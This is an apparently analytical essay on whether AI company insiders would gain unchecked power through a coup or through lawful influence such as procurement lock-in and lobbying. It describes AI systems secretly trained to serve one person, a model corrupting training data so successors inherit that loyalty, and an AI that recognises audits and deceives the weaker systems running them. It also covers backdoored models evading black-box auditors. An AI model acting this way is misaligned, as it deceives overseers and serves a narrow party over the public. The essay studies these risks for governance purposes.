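# Gradual Lawful Influence and Overt Seizure as Routes to Power for AI Company Insiders

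## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small, recent literature considers whether the people who run these companies could use their position to gain political power of a kind no private group has held before. Some of this work describes a coup, in which company leaders use AI to overthrow a government. Other work describes a company that gains much the same power lawfully, through sales, lobbying, advice and persuasion.

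If insiders at an AI company came to hold power that nobody could check, would they more likely have gained it through a coup or through lawful steps? Because the question is conditional, someone who thinks both are unlikely can still have a view on it. The answer matters in practice because the two routes call for different safeguards. For example, auditing military drones for backdoors could help prevent a coup, but it would not help a government that cannot afford to change supplier.

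Insiders are the executives, founders, major owners and senior staff who can direct what an AI company and its models do. The term excludes junior engineers. It also excludes presidents and generals, although the same literature also covers concerns about them.

The reason for expecting anything so drastic is that AI could replace the workers on whom large projects now depend. In *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar (2025) points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Workers in such numbers have to find the project at least tolerable, and they can quit. If AI systems did the work instead, that check would disappear. As Hadshar explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, whoever directed the systems could turn money into labour about as fast as they could buy computing power.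 Everyone else would lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold work. All this requires AI that can do most or all human work. Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history.

### Two routes to power

Overt seizure means taking control of a state by force, fraud or open defiance of its constitution. The coup is the standard case. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though coups have been rare in mature democracies. A small force can be enough if the rest of the army does not intervene. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

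Lawful accumulation means gaining political power step by step through acts that are legal at the time. Examples include selling a ministry software that it comes to rely on and paying for election advertisements. The definition says "at the time" because a company can use the power it gained under one law to get the next law written its way. The definition does not require a plan, so an executive who wants only to win the next contract can accumulate power. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about coups, writing that in the most plausible cases the person who ends up seizing a state begins by seeking something far more modest. The line between the two routes is therefore blurred in places.

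Both routes lead to power, which Stead and Hobbs define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance".

Resistance also separates influence from control. Influence changes what a government decides, while control secures an outcome even when the government resists. Suppose a ministry drops a new safety rule after a company objects. The company had influence if the ministry could have gone ahead but found the arguments persuasive. It had control, at least over that rule, if the ministry still wanted the rule but dropped it because the company could have switched off a system the ministry cannot work without. The two cases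 can look identical from outside, since the rule disappears and nobody quarrels in public. Only a real disagreement shows which one it was. Control over one decision also may not extend to others, so a firm might dictate the terms of its own contract and still have no say over taxes or war.

### When concentration becomes extreme

Extreme power concentration means that a few people make the important decisions and everyone else can no longer contest or reverse them. The world today is unequal, but power is far less concentrated than that. Hadshar estimates that no company's revenue reaches 1% of world GDP, and that Walmart's, the largest, is about 0.6%.

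Stead and Hobbs break the idea into three parts, all of which a scenario must contain. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. Second, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that the new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest it.

Acquisition can come from better models, better hardware, or being better placed than others to profit from AI that everyone has. A lead in models may build up gradually over years, or open suddenly if one company's AI starts to improve itself. Someone may also take over a lead instantly by hacking the systems or seizing them by force or by policy. Stead and Hobbs give figures showing that a few firms already dominate hardware. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer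 TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Of these firms, only Google is also among the frontier companies named above, so the same companies do not control all of the best models and the machines that run them.

Stead and Hobbs count coups, democratic backsliding and the corporate capture of governing bodies as disempowerment. They also count a firm dictating terms to governments that depend on AI infrastructure it controls, and a firm shaping what a population knows and believes. Their definition therefore covers both gradual lawful influence and overt seizure.

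Entrenchment is the hardest thing for a would-be ruler to achieve. Leaders have always needed a coalition, such as generals, senior officials or a company's board, whose members could turn on them. People could also withhold their labour, foreign rivals could apply pressure, and rulers eventually died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these limits. They also describe technological dependency, in which a society may come to need a system so badly, or lose the alternatives so completely, that it cannot give the system up.

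A successful coup would not by itself meet this definition. As 80,000 Hours observes, no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so capturing one government might be only a step towards meeting it. The definition also concerns power held by humans, whereas a related concern, gradual disempowerment, includes futures in which AI systems themselves end up in charge.

### How an AI-enabled coup would work

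Davidson and colleagues wrote their account of the first route for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize a state, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They stress that AI was far from this level when they published in April 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

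They also assume that AI labor will be abundant. On the forecast they use, the largest AI company would have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers day and night, depending on which estimate is right.

On this basis, Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty to one leader. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants who may refuse an order, and a workforce that always obeys would end that dependence. Such a workforce could arise without a plot. They imagine a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management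 says these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, including ones that prepare the ground for a coup.

The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person's interests that somebody has trained into an AI system. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until armies and ministries were running on secretly loyal models. Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can hide a goal until it has the chance to act on it. The deception was basic and easy to find, but it is unclear whether detection will keep up. Inspectors might test a model's behaviour in a vast range of situations or search its training data for traces of the loyalty. But they might lack the access to do so, or the only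 AI good enough to inspect the leading company's models might be that company's own.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, and so could a government that merges them into one project. Automated research could also put one company far ahead of the rest. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Access would also narrow within the leading company once AI had replaced the researchers who now need to use the models, and the few executives left could conceal how capable their systems had become.

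These factors reinforce one another, since openly loyal systems are the obvious tool for making secretly loyal ones. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company automates its own research, then most other work, and builds factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make a swarm of small drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head of state.

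Davidson and colleagues study the illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group, which they call "wholly illegitimate". They also discuss elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their office from within the political system. In a footnote, they mention a path they leave out of their analysis, in which an AI company with a lasting monopoly outgrows the state. Such a company could "legitimately buy control over the vast majority of resources in the country" and effectively become the government, perhaps without ever breaking a law. They make no claim about how plausible this is, so the omission isn't evidence that they thought it unlikely.

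### Three dynamics and an invented company

Hadshar, the third author of the coup report, also wrote a broader profile for 80,000 Hours. It first appeared in the same month as the report, and she updated it in December 2025. The profile lists three dynamics that could concentrate power. The first is AI-enabled power grabs, which are the events just described.

The second is economic forces. Governments today have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and employed, because citizens pay the taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear, and elections might be too infrequent to make up for it. A company could also grow richer than the rest of the world combined. Human labour now earns roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world GDP, and a similar share might one day go to AI. Hadshar is cautious about the possibility of outgrowing the world,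 because an actor would have to start with more than half of global output, accept losses from reduced trade and stop its technology from spreading.

The third is epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act on it together. Companies may keep their most capable systems secret, or events may move too fast to follow. AI advisers may favour the firm that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody considered how training might bias them. Somebody with superior AI could run a separate persuasion campaign for every member of a legislature. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

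She expects the dynamics to work together, with wealth buying political influence and confusion protecting both. She reports that the experts she has spoken to disagree about which matters most. In the 80,000 Hours interview she described a "softer power approach", in which elections continue but decide little. Firms and states with the best AI turn public opinion against their opponents and offer other actors favours in return for being left alone.

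The profile illustrates the combination with a made-up company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government is afraid of losing the race and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

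By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox, which would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if he blocks it, AI assistants tell citizens who ask that the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright, "but they don't need to", because their systems draft most of its proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members.

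80,000 Hours presents the story as very stylised. It illustrates an outcome but is not evidence of how likely that outcome is. It is also not a pure case of the lawful route. Council seats, supply contracts and policy advice are all legal on their face, but the council's AI systems covertly favour Apex. That would be a secret loyalty if somebody had trained it into them, though the story does not specify whether anyone did.

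## Where lawful influence ends and seizure begins

A route to power can be lawful or unlawful, slow or sudden, aimless or planned, and public or secret, and these traits often combine in ways people don't expect. Years of bribery are unlawful but slow, while a merger is lawful and can change an industry in a week. People tend to picture a coup as unlawful, sudden, planned and secret until the day it happens, and lawful influence as the opposite in all four respects.

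These contrasts matter because they affect who can respond. Prosecutors can act only if somebody has broken a law. Voters and legislatures need time to respond, so a fast change is harder for them to stop. If there is a plan, colleagues can expose it and investigators can catch the people behind it. Journalists and opponents can object only to what they can see.

### Planned and unplanned concentration

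In her 2025 notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar sorts scenarios by whether somebody sought the power or it emerged from decisions that nobody coordinated. She finds this more useful than sorting them into sudden and gradual. A deliberate power grab could unfold over many years of democratic backsliding. Her cartoon version is a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan to turn their country into a dictatorship and then take over the rest of the world. An unintended scenario could unfold within months. Competing companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone had built defences, and most people could then lose the ability to act in their own interests.

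One commenter objected that every system that survives seeks power, so the real difference must be timescale. Hadshar conceded that "emergent" was a vague term and that planning and timescale are correlated, but she still thought they were distinct. She proposed asking whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power. She treats this as a matter of degree, expects most scenarios to involve both planned and unplanned concentration, and doesn't think the unplanned kind is obviously less bad.

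Her ranking makes sense for explaining why power became concentrated. It is less helpful to a legislature that, whatever anyone intended, has six months to respond instead of ten years. Intent is also hard to establish from outside a company.

### Five cases

The table classes five cases by the four contrasts. A sole-source contract is one that a government awards without competing bids.

| Case | Lawful? | Sudden? | Planned? | Open? |
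|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company wins a sole-source contract on merit | Yes | The award is, the dependence isn't | The sale, perhaps not the power | Mostly |
| A company lobbies for a law that permits what it wants to do | Yes, if it waits for the law | Slow campaign, single vote | Yes, at least the law | Partly |
| A company sells a secretly loyal model through ordinary procurement | Only on the surface | Depends on the design | Yes | No |
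| A company refuses to sell its best model to anyone | Normally | No clear date | Varies | The refusal may be, the capability may not |
| A chief executive rises through persuasion | Only on the surface | Early sabotage, slow rise | The means, not yet the end | The power is, its cause isn't |

The sole-source contract looks least like a seizure, but how sudden and deliberate it seems depends on whether one considers the signing or the dependence that follows. Officials sign the contract in a day, but their staff may take years to forget how to work without the system. The company planned to win the contract, but its executives may never have thought about political power. They could still be able to dictate terms when the contract is up for renewal.

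Lobbying complicates the legal distinction between influence and seizure because it can change what is legal. Suppose the law forbids a company from training models on medical records. The company lobbies, the legislature changes the law, and the company begins training. If it had started a month before the vote, it would have gained the same advantage by breaking the law. Elected leaders can also change laws that constrain them, but a company has to persuade a legislature it doesn't belong to. Legality still matters here because opponents of the change had a chance to argue and vote against it.

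A secretly loyal model is a mixed case. The loyalty is planned and hidden by definition, but the sale might follow every procurement rule. Hiding the loyalty from the buyer would probably be fraud, so the case falls under overt seizure despite the secrecy.

How quickly a secretly loyal AI could help its beneficiary gain power depends on whether its loyalty is narrow or broad. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* draws this distinction. A model with a narrow loyalty might wait for a password and then insert a single vulnerability into some code. One with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its beneficiary in every interaction, so the advantage could build up over years. The agenda describes an experiment that produced narrow loyalties, in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular beneficiary under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic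 access, who could test the models only from outside, failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general structure. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad loyalties.

In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, Grok had no secret loyalty in the defined sense, which requires intent. But someone who asked it a political question would have been in much the same position whether or not the behaviour was intended.

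Openness may also matter more than Hadshar's ranking suggests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a company writes into its model's published specification. Those remedies can't work against a loyalty that nobody outside the company knows about, even though both loyalties are equally planned.

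The refusal to sell a model is hard to classify because all four contrasts sort acts, and a refusal to sell is an omission. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they have not released. A company might hold a model back because criminals could misuse it, because its executives want to keep the advantage, or for both reasons. Either way, the company would have exclusive access, which Davidson and colleagues list as a risk factor for coups. Outsiders may know that an unreleased model exists but have little idea what it can do.

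### The quiet takeover

Kastner (2025) describes the chief executive's rise in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecasts. In 2027 the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that refuses no request and keeps no logs. He persuades a few submissive employees to grant him extra access to the company's systems by telling them he is investigating spies. The model then corrupts the training data for OpenBrain's next AI, which becomes secretly loyal to him and passes the loyalty on to its successor. He puts off deciding how to use that loyalty.

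Much of what follows happens in public. The AI and the committee overseeing it lobby for a merger of all American projects, which in practice leaves OpenBrain's AI running everywhere. The AI also writes the executive's speeches and slightly favours him on social media. An ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. The executive gradually replaces the other advisers with his own loyalists, until the president is a figurehead and foreign diplomats negotiate with the executive first. By then he could probably stage a military coup through backdoors in autonomous weapons, but he has no need to. Kastner expects a takeover by a chief executive to look more like this than like a coup, because a coup would cause unnecessary turmoil and resistance.

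The story begins with sabotage, so the later persuasion rests on a fraud that the people being persuaded don't know about. If it began with the speeches, it would be a case of lawful persuasion. Kastner notes that a takeover could also happen without secret loyalties. A company's published specification might be vague about whom the model ultimately serves, and the employees who noticed might be loyal to the chief executive or feel powerless to object. It would then be much harder to say where persuasion had turned into seizure.

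The scenario makes the strong assumptions that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. Kastner concedes that the first may well be false. Members of his team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and they cover both coups and quiet takeovers, so they don't show which route is more likely.

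### A working test for control

The four contrasts describe how a company gained its power, but not how much it has. A more practical test of how much it has is whether the government can still investigate, tax, regulate, replace or break up the company against its will. While the government can do all of these, the company has influence but not control. Each time the government loses one of these abilities, the company gains control over that matter. If nobody could do any of them, the company would be beyond the state's reach.

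*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a thought experiment that shows how to apply such a test. The philosopher Niko Kolodny proposed it, without endorsing it, as a way to tell when one person is under another's power. We imagine that one of them decides to interfere with the other, hold everyone else's decisions fixed as far as possible, and see whether the interference happens. Here, we imagine that the government decides to replace a supplier and the supplier resists. If the replacement goes through with no more harm than the country can bear, the supplier had only influence.

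By this standard, the winner of the sole-source contract has only influence as long as another supplier could take over, and so does the company that lobbied for its law as long as a later legislature could repeal it. The case of the withheld model is harder to judge because it depends on whether officials can find out what the model does and whether they could manage if the company defied them.

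The government must have these abilities in practice as well as on paper. In Kastner's story, rival companies use their own AI to audit OpenBrain's for hidden loyalties, with the government's permission. The audit finds nothing, because OpenBrain's AI can recognise the tests and deceive the weaker systems running them. The government can still legally investigate, but it can no longer learn anything by doing so. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems being evaluated. Both measures would help governments keep these abilities in practice.

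Losing the ability to investigate is especially serious, because officials who don't know what a company is doing won't know when to use their other powers. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post, Hadshar suggests that the loss of people's ability to make sense of events might become irreversible early on. Her 2025 notes distinguish formal checks, such as laws and elections, from soft checks, such as access to information, and from the wide distribution of wealth and force. The abilities in the test are mostly formal checks, which she worries about much more when wealth, force and understanding are already concentrated among a few people.

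The test would miss a company that shaped officials' views so thoroughly that they never wanted to regulate it. The company would count as merely influential, because officials would succeed if they did decide to regulate it. Assessors therefore also need to ask whether officials could have reached a different view using information from other sources.

The result also depends on the government in question. A small country may be unable to replace or regulate a foreign company that the US government could still break up. A president who could destroy any company on a whim would pass easily, so passing does not show that a country's arrangement of power is sound.

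### Why legality does not settle legitimacy

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to a company's control in this sense even if the company gained it without breaking a law or abusing its position. In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), he holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. On Pettit's view the slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* adds the example of a colony whose imperial ruler rarely interferes but could govern it however it liked. The entry applies the same idea to private groups that gain uncontrolled power over other citizens.

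The example of the slave also shows why legality is not enough, since the law gave the master his power. A law can permit a person to act without controlling how he acts. Republican writers disagree about what such control requires. Some say it requires effective rules that everyone knows and that hold up when circumstances change. A company that could have any inconvenient rule rewritten would not be controlled in that sense.

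Others want the people affected to have control themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse to give it back tonight, but only because she set those terms. A supplier is in Bob's position if the government can enforce the contract and end it. If the supplier sets the terms and the government can't leave, the government is closer to a slave's position.

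Domination in this sense means uncontrolled power, which is not the same as unjust or illegitimate power. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit connects domination to legitimacy for states, arguing that only an approach based on control ensures that a state does not dominate its people. Applying this to companies takes a further argument, but the extension is natural if a company comes to hold power comparable to a state's. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies Pettit's idea to the people who run social media and advertising algorithms. He argues that they can influence elections while states struggle to hold them accountable, because the companies operate across borders and innovate quickly.

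Defenders of the companies can reply that influence won by persuasion and good products is ordinary pluralism, in which organised groups such as unions, churches, farmers and newspapers compete to shape what a government does. An official who buys the best software, or changes her mind after hearing a good argument, has used her judgement. Republican theorists can accept much of this. The Stanford entry reports Pettit's view that markets as such need not involve domination, and notes that well-ordered ones might even reduce it.

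Simpson's objection to Pettit gives the reply some support. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower him if they cooperated. Simpson argues that, by Pettit's reasoning, the slave is still dominated, since only their goodwill protects him. But everyone lives among people who could gang up on them, so nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on civic virtue. If he is right, a company's ability to misuse its power is not enough to condemn it.

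His argument has less force if domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford entry says it does. A crowd would have to organise before it could harm anyone, whereas one executive might be able to switch off a service alone. Whether companies are just one more group in the competition is also disputed. Tully Rector, in a working paper on corporate power, points out that the state creates corporations and gives them their powers. He argues that competition then drives them to use those powers in ways that violate liberal norms. His claim is about corporations in general, and a pluralist could answer that the state can also limit the powers it grants.

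The pluralist reply holds only while the state still has that power, so it depends on the facts of each case. It works well for the sole-source contract when officials sign it, but less well each year if the other suppliers disappear. It doesn't work at all for the secretly loyal model, because the buyer could not judge what the company was really selling.

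## How governments come to depend on an AI vendor

A government depends on a vendor when it can't drop that vendor without serious cost or loss of function. It can become dependent through a series of purchases that each looked sensible at the time. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2024) warned federal agencies that choosing one vendor's AI system can limit what they are able to buy later.

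### From a cheap trial to a hard renewal

Dependence often starts with a very low price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the US government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Google followed at 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. At these prices, officials have little reason to compare rivals carefully or to plan how they would leave a vendor later.

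Staff then build their work around the product. In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its personnel can use commercial AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all of them to make the tools part of their daily work immediately, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The site's version of Grok offers reusable playbooks that "capture and scale institutional knowledge". An office that stores its knowledge this way may have to write much of it down again if it stops using Grok.

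When an agency's staff no longer do a task, they forget how to do it, and the agency stops hiring for it. The agency may also lose the skill to judge what it is buying. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace this loss to the late 1970s, when the US government began to outsource more of its military technology and shed its own capacity to make weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. They argue that the military has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents its AI. Vendors can also benefit from staff losses they did not cause. According to the commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*, retirements, buyouts and layoffs have depleted the workforce that handles acquisitions.

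Security accreditation keeps rivals out. Vendors that sell cloud-based AI to federal agencies need authorization under the FedRAMP programme, which JD Supra describes as an initial gate to the market. The Defense Department also grades systems by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, while levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks.

When GenAI.mil opened, Google already had level 5 authorization (Google Cloud, 2025), and its Gemini models were the only ones on the site. The department announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but staff couldn't use it until 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Google therefore had no competitors on the site for almost nine months, even though the department wanted them there.

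### Hold-up at renewal

The economist Oliver Williamson explained why a buyer's position can worsen after it signs a contract. Some investments are worth much less outside one particular relationship, such as a clerk's knowledge of one vendor's software or a database that an agency has rebuilt to suit it. Many vendors compete on similar terms before the purchase, but afterwards only the incumbent benefits from these investments. Williamson called this change from a competitive market to a negotiation between two parties the "fundamental transformation". Because no contract can provide for every future event, one party can later demand better terms by threatening to walk away, which economists call hold-up.

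A hypothetical ministry is renewing a three-year contract for an AI system that processes benefit claims. Switching vendors would cost it $30 million for moving records, rebuilding software connections, retraining staff and lost work during the change. A rival with the necessary accreditation would provide an equally good service for $55 million. The ministry should therefore stay with its present vendor at any price below $85 million. The switching cost lets the vendor charge up to $30 million more than its rival.

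| Situation at renewal | Rival's price | Cost of leaving | Most the vendor could charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has accreditation yet | $55m | $55m | $110m |
| One rival has it | $55m | $30m | $85m |
| Several rivals have it and compete | $40m | $30m | $70m |
| Several rivals compete, and the ministry kept its data and skills portable | $40m | $10m | $50m |

If no rival is accredited, the ministry loses another $25 million of work while it waits for one to qualify. The first accredited rival removes that delay. Further rivals don't make leaving cheaper, but competition among them lowers the price to which the vendor adds its premium. The ministry can reduce the premium itself only by making it easier to leave.

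The ministry might not have to pay the maximum, because the vendor would also lose something if the talks failed. The ministry could also have asked for an initial discount to offset the later premium. Vendors that expect to profit from renewals have reason to offer such discounts to win the first contract, so a $1 offer could be part of a fair price overall.

The danger is greater when the vendor wants something other than money. Suppose several rivals compete and the vendor matches their price of $40 million, but asks the ministry to drop an audit requirement. If the audits are worth less to the ministry than the $30 million cost of leaving, the ministry does better to give in. The vendor then controls that decision in the sense defined earlier, though it couldn't make the ministry give up anything worth more to the ministry than the cost of leaving. The ministry may also undervalue the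 audits, because it pays for lost work out of its own budget while the public bears most of the harm from weaker oversight.

### The American record, 2024 to 2026

In roughly two years, the US military went from a few specialised deployments of frontier models to offering them to its whole workforce. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to put such models on classified government networks. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude models run on those networks through the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by the software company Palantir.

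In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reports that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI takes on more complex tasks than answering questions. Anthropic's contract was a two-year agreement to build prototypes.

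The near-free offers to civilian agencies followed that summer, and GenAI.mil opened on 9 December. By early February 2026 it had more than a million users. The total passed 1.3 million by May and 1.7 million by the end of August, out of more than three million personnel, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. These figures count anyone who has logged in even once, so they don't measure how many people would struggle without the site. Early users praised it mainly for administrative work such as writing memos and making presentations, which another chatbot could probably handle.

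On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was absent because in February the government had ordered agencies to stop using its model, Claude, after a dispute over limits on Claude's military use.

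Depending on these classified systems could be much more serious than depending on a chatbot. Maven combines data from military sensors and other sources with tools that turn it into strike recommendations. A replacement would have to connect to the same data, and commanders would have to learn to trust it, possibly in the middle of a war.

### What the contracts allow

Vendors and officials have fought hardest over permitted use. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the department 180 days to include a standard clause permitting "any lawful use" in its contracts for AI services. Tillipman explains that the clause removes restrictions that go further than the law. Hegseth also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

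The disclosed terms of OpenAI's agreement with the department refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman points out that this leaves their interpretation largely to the government. But OpenAI says it runs the models only in the cloud, controls access to them, and can update the filters that block forbidden uses. This gives it a practical way to refuse requests, even ones the government considers lawful. The disclosed terms don't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use.

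Much less is public about the eight classified agreements. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that his department had given Congress no details of the agreements beyond the permission for lawful operational use. Warren (2026) requested the full text and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. Without such details, Congress can't judge how easily the department could leave any of the agreements.

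Civilian agencies have clearer rules on leaving a vendor. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires them to include contract terms that stop switching from becoming prohibitively expensive. These terms might require the vendor to transfer knowledge to the agency, make data and models portable, or give the agency rights to code produced under the contract. The memo also suggests favouring vendors that avoid exclusive discounts and minimum spending requirements. But it exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, so it doesn't cover the purchases where dependence could do the most damage.

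In March 2026, GSA proposed a stricter clause for its own contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. Vendors would also have had to let agencies export all their data, including conversation histories, in open formats. Before replacing a major version of a model, vendors would have had to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for 30 days.

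Industry objected to the draft, and in June GSA limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. A vendor whose contract is ended for breaking its terms may have to help pay for removing the system, but FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected order's value.

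The final clause also covers data portability and exit planning. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the government owns its data and anything the vendor makes specially for it, while the vendor keeps the underlying model. The clause should therefore make it easier for an agency to switch vendors, but the agency can take only its records to a competitor, not the model its staff have learned to use.

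### One vendor, a handful, or the firms beneath them

The Defense Department says that buying from several companies solves the problem. When it announced Grok's addition to GenAI.mil, it claimed to be "eliminating vendor lock" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). This is partly true. An officer who dislikes Gemini's summary of a report can now ask ChatGPT for another, and Google would find it harder to raise its price.

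Competition among vendors can also give the government more bargaining power. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the eight agreements would push Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government it would do whatever officials wanted.

Vendors on the same approved list may not be able to replace one another. If one office has built its procedures in Grok's playbooks and another in custom versions of ChatGPT, each may be stuck with its own supplier. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* quotes a defence official who called GenAI.mil "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". If offices are locked in this way, the department has spread its dependence without reducing it. Reducing it would require a second vendor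 with accreditation for the same task and access to the same data, and staff who know how to move the work across. Regular trial runs would show whether they could.

A government that can replace any single vendor may still depend on the vendors as a group. If three companies supplied every model with the required accreditation and all three opposed a new tax, the government couldn't respond by buying elsewhere. The companies would have this leverage even if they didn't conspire. It would still be weaker than a monopolist's, because each company could gain business by siding with the government, and they often want different things from it.

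The eight companies on the classified list also provide fewer than eight independent sources of frontier AI. Only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google are among the frontier developers considered here. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud providers, and Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter. Two competing models may also run in the same company's data centres or on the same chips, in which case switching between them would not reduce a government's dependence on that cloud provider or chipmaker.

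The firm that combines these parts into a working system may be the hardest to replace. Google was the Pentagon's main industry partner on Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over its contract. This suggests the military can cope with losing a vendor, but it later became reliant on the replacement. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. The military can replace a language model inside Maven and still depend on Palantir as much as before.

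Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee important parts of its AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. They accept that this would cost more at first, and they don't propose that the government stop buying commercial technology. This has an advantage over adding more vendors, because officials who understand and control the data can change models, clouds or integrators more easily.

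### The state as a dominant buyer

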